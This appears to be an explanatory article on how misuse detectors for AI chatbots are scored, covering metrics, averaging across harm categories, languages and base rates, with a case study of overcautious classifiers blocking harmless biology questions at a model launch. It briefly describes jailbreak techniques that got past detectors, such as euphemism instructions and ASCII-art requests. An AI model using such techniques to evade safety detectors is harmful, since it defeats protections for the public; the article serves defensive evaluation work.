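# What aggregate scores hide when misuse detectors are evaluated for deployment

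## What misuse detectors do and how they are scored

A misuse detector is an automated system that scores a request, response, conversation or account for likely harmful use. AI companies run detectors alongside their chatbots and coding agents to catch people who want help with, for example, chemical weapons or ransomware. Online platforms run similar systems on users' posts. A detector is separate from the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it exists largely because that training can fail. For example, a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, may produce an answer the model would otherwise withhold. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring as one of five current practices against the gravest misuse, along with data filtering, safety training, access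 control and testing before release.

Developers and researchers usually compare detectors by an aggregate score, a single number that summarizes performance over a collection of test cases. The score is convenient and may accurately describe performance on the test. But it may not predict how the detector will behave in deployment, where the traffic is different, the detector runs at one particular threshold, and its decisions have consequences for the people whose requests it flags.

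### What goes in, and what follows a flag

The simplest detector takes only the user's prompt as input. Others take the model's response, or the whole *exchange*, meaning prompt and response together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told a model to call sensitive chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A classifier given only that answer has little evidence of misuse, while one also given the instruction is much more likely to catch it. When paid testers tried to break both designs, they found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against an older pair of separate prompt and response classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against an exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but that estimate is based on only two vulnerabilities.

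A detector's input can also include more than what the user typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services among the inputs its classifiers check, so an uploaded document can trigger a flag. Some detection happens later, over a log of many conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal.

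Responses to a flag vary just as much. The operator may refuse the request. Anthropic often prefers a *fallback*, sending the flagged request to a weaker model. For example, when a user asks Claude Opus 5.5 for something that looks like offensive hacking, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, with a notice of the switch. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning rather than sending them to a weaker model. It did not always tell users about fallbacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began showing Fable 5 users the fallback for requests about building advanced AI only after AI researchers complained.

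For two of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Accounts that accumulate enough suspicious activity may go to automated and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them. OpenAI also trained its later model, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also lists referral to law enforcement as a response to severe cases. A false alarm may therefore mean a brief pause for one user and the loss of an account for another, but a plain count of false alarms gives both the same weight.

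### The main kinds of detector

A *trained classifier* is a model, often a small language model, that developers fine-tune on labelled examples to output a probability of harm. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are trained on synthetic examples that other models wrote to fit a set of rules about what is and is not allowed.

A *prompted language model* needs no special training. The developer gives a general-purpose model a written policy along with the conversation and takes its answer as the verdict. This is quick to set up and easy to change, but it means running a second language model on every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that this could double the cost of a service if the monitor is as capable as the model it checks. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies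 content against whatever policy a developer supplies, found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate.

A *linear probe* needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it uses numbers the language model has already computed. For every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, the model produces long lists of numbers, its internal *activations*. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. However, probes can generalise poorly. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones unless the probe's design changed. A new version of the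 underlying model also generally needs a new probe.

A *cascade* combines these detectors. One that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. The system then used a weighted combination of the two scores to decide each escalated case, and it flagged 0.05% of queries overall. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies cases it scores very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest, about 8% of cases in one configuration.

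Readers need to know whether a published score for a cascade describes one stage or the whole system. False alarms are more acceptable at the first stage, which uses less compute, because its flags only trigger a second check. But in a simple cascade, the second stage never checks misuse that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 95% of misuse and the second catches 95% of what it receives, the system catches about 90%, which is lower than either stage's own score.

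### From a score to the usual metrics

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. OpenAI's free moderation service returns one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen harm categories, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

Evaluators test a detector by comparing its decisions with *reference labels*, which are judgements by people or models that the test treats as the truth. At a fixed threshold, every case has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is misuse the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is misuse it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless case it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless case it lets through.

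On a balanced test set of 1,000 misuse conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, a detector that flags 90% of the misuse and 1% of the harmless conversations produces 900 true positives, 100 false negatives, 10 false positives and 990 true negatives.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real misuse that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
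| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are real misuse | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 910 = 98.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that it gets right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 1,890 / 2,000 = 94.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.94 |
| Flag rate | Share of all cases that it flags, rightly or wrongly | (TP + FP) / all cases | 910 / 2,000 = 45.5% |

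garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the documentation for a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, ranks detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and puts anything above 0.8 in its "Excellent" tier. The argument for F1 is that precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only a single blatant case has perfect precision. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so inflating just one of them doesn't produce a high score.

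F1 also has limitations, which are easier to see when the formula is written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It ignores true negatives and weighs a miss the same as a false alarm. A second detector that misses only 11 of the 1,000 misuse conversations but flags 110 of the harmless ones would also have an F1 of 0.94. The two detectors would tie in a ranking by F1, even though the second flags eleven times as many harmless conversations and lets through about a ninth as much misuse.

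Another difference among the metrics matters more once a detector leaves the laboratory. The formula for recall uses only misuse cases, and the formula for the false-positive rate only harmless ones, so changing the mix of the two leaves both figures alone. Precision, accuracy, F1 and the flag rate all depend on *prevalence*, the share of all cases that are real misuse. For the flag rate the dependence is simple:

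flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

In the example, the detector flags 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455 of conversations, and no working chatbot refuses 45.5% of its conversations. The 98.9% precision also assumes that half of all conversations are misuse, and the same detector's precision can be much lower on ordinary traffic. Developers know that misuse is rarer in real traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, but assumed that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic.

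The flag rate is useful in practice because measuring it requires no labels. It is a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate, so if a detector does better than chance, its false-positive rate can't be higher than its flag rate. But the flag rate depends on whose traffic the detector screens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

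All the metrics in the table require a threshold. AUROC does without one. It is the chance that a random misuse case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(misuse score > harmless score) + ½ P(misuse score = harmless score)

To compute AUROC on the example's test set, an evaluator would compare every misuse conversation with every harmless one, a million pairs, and take the share in which the misuse conversation scores higher. A value of 1 means every misuse conversation scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The four counts above fix only one point on that curve, so they are compatible with any AUROC from 0.891 to 0.999. An AUROC alone also does not give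 the recall or the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

### The decisions that rest on a score

The most obvious use of these scores is choosing a detector. In the gpt-oss-safeguard report, OpenAI compares models by F1 on public test sets. On ToxicChat, one of those sets, the 20-billion-parameter version scored 79.9% and the 120-billion-parameter version 79.3%, so a developer choosing by that score would take the smaller model and save money.

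Developers also use scores to set thresholds. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary, non-cyber requests. In a post about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes widening a "safety margin" by deliberately blocking more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. False-positive rates also affect billing. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output appears, but only in the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

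Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer deciding whether to release a model that crosses a threshold of dangerous capability must assess its safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published end-to-end recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The test cases were deliberately hard, a mixture of borderline production traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. The share of real cyber misuse that the system catches could therefore be higher or lower than 80.6%.

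A regulator judging whether safeguards are adequate needs figures that mean the same thing across companies. Anthropic proposes a common severity scale for jailbreaks for much the same reason, saying that developers and governments have no agreed terms for describing how serious a jailbreak is.

A single score is enough for any of these decisions only if several conditions hold. The detector must perform about equally well in every harm category, and OpenAI's figures for biology and cybersecurity are evidence against this. Misuse must be about as common in deployment as in the test, at least if the score is precision or F1, and the threshold must be the one the operator will use. The unit of counting must suit the decision, because it can change the score. For one system, OpenAI reports biology recall of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for generated text and 94.8% overall. The reference labels must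 also be right. OpenAI measures recall for its image generator only over images that a model grader, by a consensus of ten judgements, found to break its policy, so the measure leaves out any harmful images that the grader passed. The score must weigh misses against false alarms roughly as the operator would, but F1 weighs them equally however serious the miss is. Finally, the attacks must stay the same as those in the fixed test set, but in deployment a person who has just been refused can rephrase the request and try again.

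## Averages across harm categories and groups of users

OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 in biology and cybersecurity are 14 points apart, and their simple average is about 88%. That average alone doesn't show the gap or which subject was weaker. Most test sets mix many more than two kinds of misuse, and a category the detector handles poorly lowers the overall score more when the test set contains more examples of it.

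### How the test set sets the weights

A *pooled average* counts every case equally. Suppose a test set has N misuse cases, of which n_c belong to category c, and the detector's recall in that category is R_c. The detector then catches n_c × R_c cases in each category, and dividing the total by N gives

pooled recall = Σ (n_c / N) × R_c

Pooled recall is an average of the category recalls, weighted by each category's share of the misuse cases in the test. A *macro average* gives every category the same weight, however many cases it has.

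The two can disagree badly. Take a test set with 900 harassment cases, 80 fraud cases and 20 requests for help with biological weapons, and two detectors:

| Category | Cases | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 900 | 891 (99%) | 837 (93%) |
| Fraud | 80 | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| Biological weapons | 20 | 4 (20%) | 19 (95%) |
| Pooled recall | 1,000 | 95.1% | 92.8% |
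| Macro-average recall | | 63.0% | 92.7% |

Detector A has a higher pooled score than detector B, but it misses 16 of the 20 biological weapons cases, the gravest in the evaluation, while B misses one. A's six-point lead on harassment adds 5.4 points to its pooled score relative to B's, and its 75-point deficit on biological weapons subtracts only 1.5. Even if A caught all 20 biological weapons cases, its pooled score would rise by just 1.6 points.

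The ranking also depends on the mix of harm categories the evaluator chose for the test set, not only on the detectors. If the ratio of fraud to biological cases stays at four to one, A leads only when harassment makes up more than about 84% of the misuse cases. An evaluator whose misuse cases were 80% harassment would have recommended B.

Pooling is reasonable if the test has the same mix of misuse as real traffic and every miss does the same damage, because pooled recall is then the share of damage that the detector prevents. But test sets often reflect what was easy to collect, and few people would accept 16 missed requests about biological weapons in exchange for catching 54 more harassing messages.

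Reversals like this one also appear in published results, though the margins are small. *RealGuard* (2026) compares detectors of harmful responses on five public test sets and averages their F1 scores, weighting each set by its number of samples. Roblox Guard 1.0 averages 81.4 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, in a strict setting, averages 81.1. If each test set counts equally, the averages become 82.1 and 82.9, which puts Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B ahead. An average can also hide large differences between test sets. In the same results, Llama Guard 3 8B, an open detector from Meta, has a weighted F1 of 65.1 but scores 44.9 on one test set and 90.4 on another.

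### Measured gaps between categories

Weighting categories equally solves only part of the problem, because a macro average can still hide differences between categories. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eleven categories, and on 300 harmless ones. Because the categories are the same size, pooled and macro recall are nearly the same. The table gives recall for four of the detectors, in percent. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

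| Detector | All categories | Hate speech | Self-harm | Privacy | Manipulation | Cyber | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted as a detector | 89.5 | 64 | 67 | 93 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6 | 83 | 91 | 79 | 82 | 92 | 98 |
| OpenAI's free moderation service | 74.1 | 76 | 87 | 46 | 38 | 90 | 88 |
| analyze-text (one run only) | 52.9 | 90 | 90 | 13 | 26 | 7 | 51 |

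GPT-5.2 and Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, have the same overall figure. Yet a mental-health service that chose GPT-5.2 would miss a third of the self-harm prompts, compared with about one in eleven with Lakera Guard, while a company worried about privacy would do better with GPT-5.2. Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of the harmless prompts, and GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3%. The detector in the last row seems to be built for abusive posts, since it catches 90% of hate speech but 7% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

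Detector A in the worked example is atypical of this group. Sixteen of the 24 detectors caught at least 95% of the CBRN prompts, and the weak spots were more often hate speech, self-harm, manipulation or misinformation-like content. This is only partly reassuring, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content. Their CBRN prompts are plainly harmful, while a person with real expertise might well ask something that looks more like ordinary science.

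An earlier version of the benchmark shows a different kind of gap. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, used 30 plainly worded harmful prompts per category and then more than 5,000 adversarial prompts, which dressed requests up as role-play, encoded text and other jailbreaks. LLM Guard, an open-source detector that focuses on jailbreaks, caught 79.9% of the adversarial harmful prompts and 0.2% of the plain ones. In most categories, including malware and CBRN, it caught no plain prompts at all. (The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of these two columns the wrong way round: the results by category, which cover plain prompts, match the column headed adversarial.)

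The benchmark's overall score gives a quarter of its weight to recall on adversarial prompts, a quarter to recall on plain prompts and half to the share of harmless prompts that the detector lets through. LLM Guard flagged no harmless prompts, so its score was

0.25 × 0.799 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 1.000 = 0.70

A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.50. An operator might still want a detector like LLM Guard, because the chatbot's own safety training will refuse many plain requests. But the operator can't tell from the 0.70 score that the detector depends almost completely on that training.

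Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models, when simply asked whether a prompt is harmful, beat specialised detectors. A year later, Waibl and colleagues found that this depends on the task. The best specialised detectors matched the best general models on ordinary harmful prompts, but on jailbreaks the general models usually had higher recall and fewer false alarms. An average over both tasks would have hidden this difference. Detector performance also varies as much across attack techniques as across harm categories. The median detector in *BELLS-O* caught only 11.6% of harmful requests written as ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form the shapes of letters.

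Dividing harms into finer categories reveals wider gaps in detector performance. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents, covering areas such as social media, finance, law and hiring. They had loosely restricted language models write examples that broke each rule, then had a model lightly edit each example into a harmless counterpart. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the mean F1 of 19 detectors was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. On rules drawn from Reddit's policies, Granite Guardian 3B had the highest mean recall, 85%, but it caught 27% of the cases in one of the twelve categories, and no detector caught more than a third of them.

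In the same data, Llama Guard's average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and its F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But its F1 on hate speech fell from a peak of 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. A platform whose main problem is hate speech could have had slightly worse protection after upgrading from the third version to the fourth.

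Many of the rules probably cover misuse that the detectors' developers did not set out to catch. Several detectors score close to zero on financial misconduct, for example, and it seems unlikely that anyone trained them to detect it. Such a score reflects a detector's coverage more than its skill, but an operator in finance still needs to know it.

Low scores in a category can also come from how the category is defined. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives results for five models of very different sizes on seven categories. Llama Guard 3 8B has a macro-average F1 of 0.556, but its F1 on individual categories ranges from 0.384 to 0.775. All five models do poorly on the same three categories, including sensitive information. When models that differ this much do poorly on the same categories, unclear definitions or labels are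 the more likely explanation, and a larger model would not fix them.

Not every detector has a weak category. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its detector, ARBITER, had F1 scores between 86.6% and 100% in all fourteen categories of one test set. The version tested is named after the dataset that supplied the test, so it had probably trained on similar examples, and its scores could vary more between categories on unfamiliar data. The average may be safe to rely on here, but a reader can only learn that by seeing the score for each category.

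### Languages, places and groups of users

Averages over people raise the same problem, and researchers worked on it well before chatbots. Some early toxicity classifiers gave harmless comments high scores because they mentioned a group such as gay people or Muslims. In 2019, researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, proposed *subgroup AUC*, which is AUROC computed only on comments that mention one group. A classifier could have an excellent AUROC overall and a poor one for comments about a particular religion. HateCheck, published in 2021, is a suite of short test cases sorted by what they test, such as reclaimed slurs or replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, with a separate score for each type.

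Recent work extends this to the languages people use with chatbots. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of detectors scored highest when the test was in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97.3 in English, but users should not expect that score in other languages. *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports that existing detectors' F1 scores on a Chinese-language test differ by more than 50 points between categories. The size of this gap should be treated with some caution, because the developers built both the test and a competing detector that scores higher on it.

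*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data, so English isn't always the safest language. The study measured whether chatbots refuse, without a separate detector, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of detectors. It does suggest that operators have to test each language, because a language's prominence online may not predict how safe it is.

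Even a single language can be too broad a category. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested detectors on 665 prompts in the Chinese used in Taiwan, drawn largely from a popular bulletin board and a local chatbot. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, or 44%. About 69% of the misses were mock questions, a convention of Taiwanese internet slang in which the writer insults someone through what reads literally as a request for gossip.

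Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts. In its strict setting, it flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of which were about politics. One asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. The overall false-positive rate of 3.9% hides how heavily these errors fell on people who wanted to discuss politics.

Chu and colleagues also trained their own detector for Taiwan, which caught 94% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. Its training examples came from the same pool as the test, which gave it an advantage. The other two detectors' failures don't depend on that comparison, and a general Mandarin score could easily have hidden them. If Taiwanese prompts made up 2% of a Mandarin test, a detector that caught 56% of them and 95% of the rest would score 94% overall.

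### The launch of Claude Fable 5

False alarms are averaged in the same way as misses. An overall flag rate is the average of the flag rates for each kind of request, weighted by how common each kind is. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much the overall rate can differ from the rates for particular kinds of request in a deployed system.

Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

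Within days, users reported something that sounded quite different. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says its writer asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got the weaker model.

A pseudonymous user measured the effect more systematically in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark. The user sent each question separately, with the same instructions, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them.

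| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one on why natural selection favours tall giraffes. In this set-up, Fable 5's safeguards returned an error message, so the user didn't get an answer from Opus 4.8 either.

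The user's 36% (43 out of 120) is easily compatible with Anthropic's 5%, so the gap doesn't show that the company understated the problem. The 36% is itself an average, weighted by the user's decision to take half the questions from biology, chemistry and medicine. A probe made up only of mathematics and philosophy would presumably have found a rate near 0%, and one made up only of high-school biology a rate near 100%. Anthropic's figure also counts sessions, which can contain one question or many. If, say, 4% of sessions touched on biology or chemistry and all of them triggered a fallback, along with 0.5% of the rest, the average would be about 4.5%, even though a biology teacher would trigger Fable 5's safeguards in every session on the subject.

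The probe is also small, and it used the first questions in each subject rather than a random selection. It is large enough to show that the classifier treated biology and mathematics differently, because blocking all 15 biology questions and none of the 15 mathematics questions would almost never happen by chance. The evidence for the more striking claim, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, is much weaker. Only four questions across those two subjects were not blocked, all in virology. If both subjects had the same underlying block rate, all four would still be in virology about one time in twenty.

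Whether these blocks were mistakes depends on the standard used. Anthropic had announced that, for the time being, Fable 5 would hand over *most* requests related to biology and chemistry, because the company no longer trusted a narrow filter for bioweapons and wanted to release the model quickly. Blocking a question about giraffes was an error if the standard is harm, since nobody can do damage with the answer, but it was more or less what Anthropic's policy intended. Readers therefore need to know which standard the evaluator used to interpret a false-positive rate.

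Benchmarking organisations found the same unevenness on a larger scale. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its overall index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another independent tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

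Vals AI's results also show that an overall index can hide the effect of safeguards almost entirely. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 filling in for refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index score by only about 0.2 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The lost points are refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5's safeguards must have refused at least 37% of the set.

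These benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary conversations do, so their fallback rates are no better than the 5% figure as an estimate of what a typical user encounters. The results also differ on cybersecurity, where Vals AI saw nearly everything refused and the pseudonymous user saw no refusals. This is probably because MMLU questions are about concepts, while practical benchmarks consist of tasks for the model to carry out. If so, even a rate for cybersecurity alone averages over two kinds of request that the classifier treats in opposite ways.

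These figures all describe a short period. By the time the Understanding AI article came out, the model was answering the question about protein normally. Anthropic soon withdrew the model, brought it back, and then loosened its safeguards.

### Other ways to average

If pooled averages hide weak categories, one response is to use a summary that is harder to fool. The *worst category* is simply the lowest recall in any of them. A *harmonic mean* divides the number of categories by the sum of one over each recall, so low values drag it down more than high values lift it. A *geometric mean*, which multiplies the k recalls and takes the k-th root, falls in between. For the two detectors in the worked example:

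| Summary of recall | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 95.1% | 92.8% |
| Macro average | 63.0% | 92.7% |
| Geometric mean | 51.8% | 92.6% |
| Harmonic mean | 40.3% | 92.6% |
| Worst category | 20.0% | 90.0% |

Every alternative ranks B first. B's scores hardly change, because it performs about equally well in every category, while A's scores fall further the more the summary penalises imbalance between categories.

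HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of detectors, takes harmonic means within each group of related test sets and a geometric mean across the groups, so that easy sets can't make up for a failure on a hard one. Mariaccia and colleagues compromised between pooled and macro averages for their three types of jailbreak. They had 3,557 narrative prompts, 548 that altered the text and 60 from automated attacks. Pooling would have given the automated attacks 1.4% of the weight, and a macro average would have given them 33%. Their formula based 70% of the weight on each type's share of the prompts and divided the other 30% equally among the types, which gave the automated attacks 11%.

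None of these methods gets rid of arbitrary weights. In a macro average, the weights depend on how the evaluator divides harms into categories. If the evaluator split harassment into five subcategories and detector A caught 99% of each, A's macro average would rise from 63% to 84% without any change in what it catches. Existing lists of harms can be similarly uneven. Waibl and colleagues rejected some because they had several entries for cyberattacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together.

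The alternatives also ignore how serious each category is. A third detector that caught 20% of harassment, 70% of fraud and 99% of biological requests would have the same macro average, harmonic mean and worst-category score as A, but many operators would much prefer it for a chatbot that can answer advanced biology questions.

A bad detector can still have a high minimum score across categories. Kang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3. The larger one's F1 varied from 14 on code generation to 82 on cybersecurity. The smaller one's stayed between 46 and 52 in every category, so it had the higher minimum, and its average was higher too. But its recall and F1 together imply that only about half of the cases it flagged were harmful. Half of the test cases were harmful, so flagging cases at random would have done about as well. Any summary of performance by category should therefore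 include the false-positive rate.

The usual objection to breaking scores down, which is partly right, is that twenty biological cases are too few to estimate recall precisely and that a report with thirty small categories will contain some alarming numbers by chance. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 90% in each of ten categories, and each category has 20 cases. The chance that at least one category will show recall of 80% or lower is about 76%. Judging detectors by their worst category would lower this detector's score because of bad luck, and would tend to lower it further if the evaluator added categories.

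The summaries that react most to weak categories are also the most sensitive to noise. If detector A caught five biological cases instead of four, its pooled recall would rise by 0.1 points, its macro average by 1.7 and its harmonic mean by 6.3. HiveTrace acknowledges that it publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals, so small differences in its ranking may be due to chance.

But noise is a poor reason to go back to pooling. The pooled score in the worked example is steady because 90% of the cases are harassment, and that doesn't make it a better measure of biological misuse. Large gaps are also visible in small samples. Even with 20 cases, the plausible range for biological recall is roughly 8% to 42% for A and 76% to 99% for B. In *BELLS-O*, with 100 prompts per category, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 on hate speech runs from 54% to 73%, well below its overall recall of 89.5%.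 The same 100 prompts can't show which of two detectors is better when they scored 85% and 83% on hate speech, so an evaluator shouldn't rank them on that result.

The better fix is to collect more cases in the categories that have few. A test set does not have to match the mix of real traffic, because anyone who has the recall for each category can apply their own weights. A payments company might expect its misuse to be 50% fraud, 49% harassment and 1% biological. With those weights, pooled recall is 83.7% for detector A and 91.5% for detector B. The company can calculate these figures from the recall for each category, but not from the pooled scores of 95.1% and 92.8% alone.

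## Rare misuse and the share of alarms that are real

The payments company can reweight recall by category to estimate how much of its misuse a detector would catch. But it can't use the result to work out how many of the detector's alarms would be real, because that depends heavily on the prevalence of misuse.

### From error rates to precision

Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Among N conversations, πN are misuse, and the detector flags πN × R of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)N × F of those. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

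precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an operator runs the detector from the first worked example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, on one million conversations, 1,000 of which are misuse. The detector flags 900 of those 1,000 and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%. About eleven in twelve alarms are false, although the detector's error rates are the same as before.

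| Prevalence | Misuse cases per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% |

As misuse becomes rarer, precision falls sharply but accuracy rises slightly, because nearly all the cases are harmless and the detector gets 99% of those right. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate than this one, at 99.9%. F1 falls from 0.94 on the balanced test to 0.15 at 0.1% prevalence, but readers can't see that drop if the evaluator publishes only the balanced figure.

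The formula is easier to use as a ratio of true alarms to false ones:

true alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / F

For the example detector, R / F is 90. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 harmless conversations for each case of misuse, so the detector produces 90 / 999, or about 0.09, true alarms per false one. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15.3%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, slightly below the prevalence.

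Computer-security researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for break-ins. The 2000 journal version (central pages reproduced as lecture slides in Beznosov, 2012, *Intrusion Detection*) uses the example of a site that logs a million records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, and each leaves ten records, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack.

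Suppose a detector screens about a million records, catches all 20 harmful ones, and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000. It raises about 10 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, the share of alarms that are real falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, that share falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who keeps opening false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to check every one.

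### How rare is misuse?

Some recent benchmarks for AI monitors report precision at a stated prevalence, and the results can change which monitor looks best. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell that an agent's steps, each innocent on its own, are leading to something unethical. When half the cases were unethical, Google's Gemma 3 27B had an average F1 of 0.839 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 0.815. At a prevalence of 8%, Gemma's precision was 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%. However, GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical cases, compared with 14% for Gemma.

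The 100% means that GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test, but a benchmark of 1,000 cases can't rule out a false-positive rate of, for example, 0.2%. At that rate, precision would be about 97% if 8% of cases were misuse, but only about 26% if 0.1% were.

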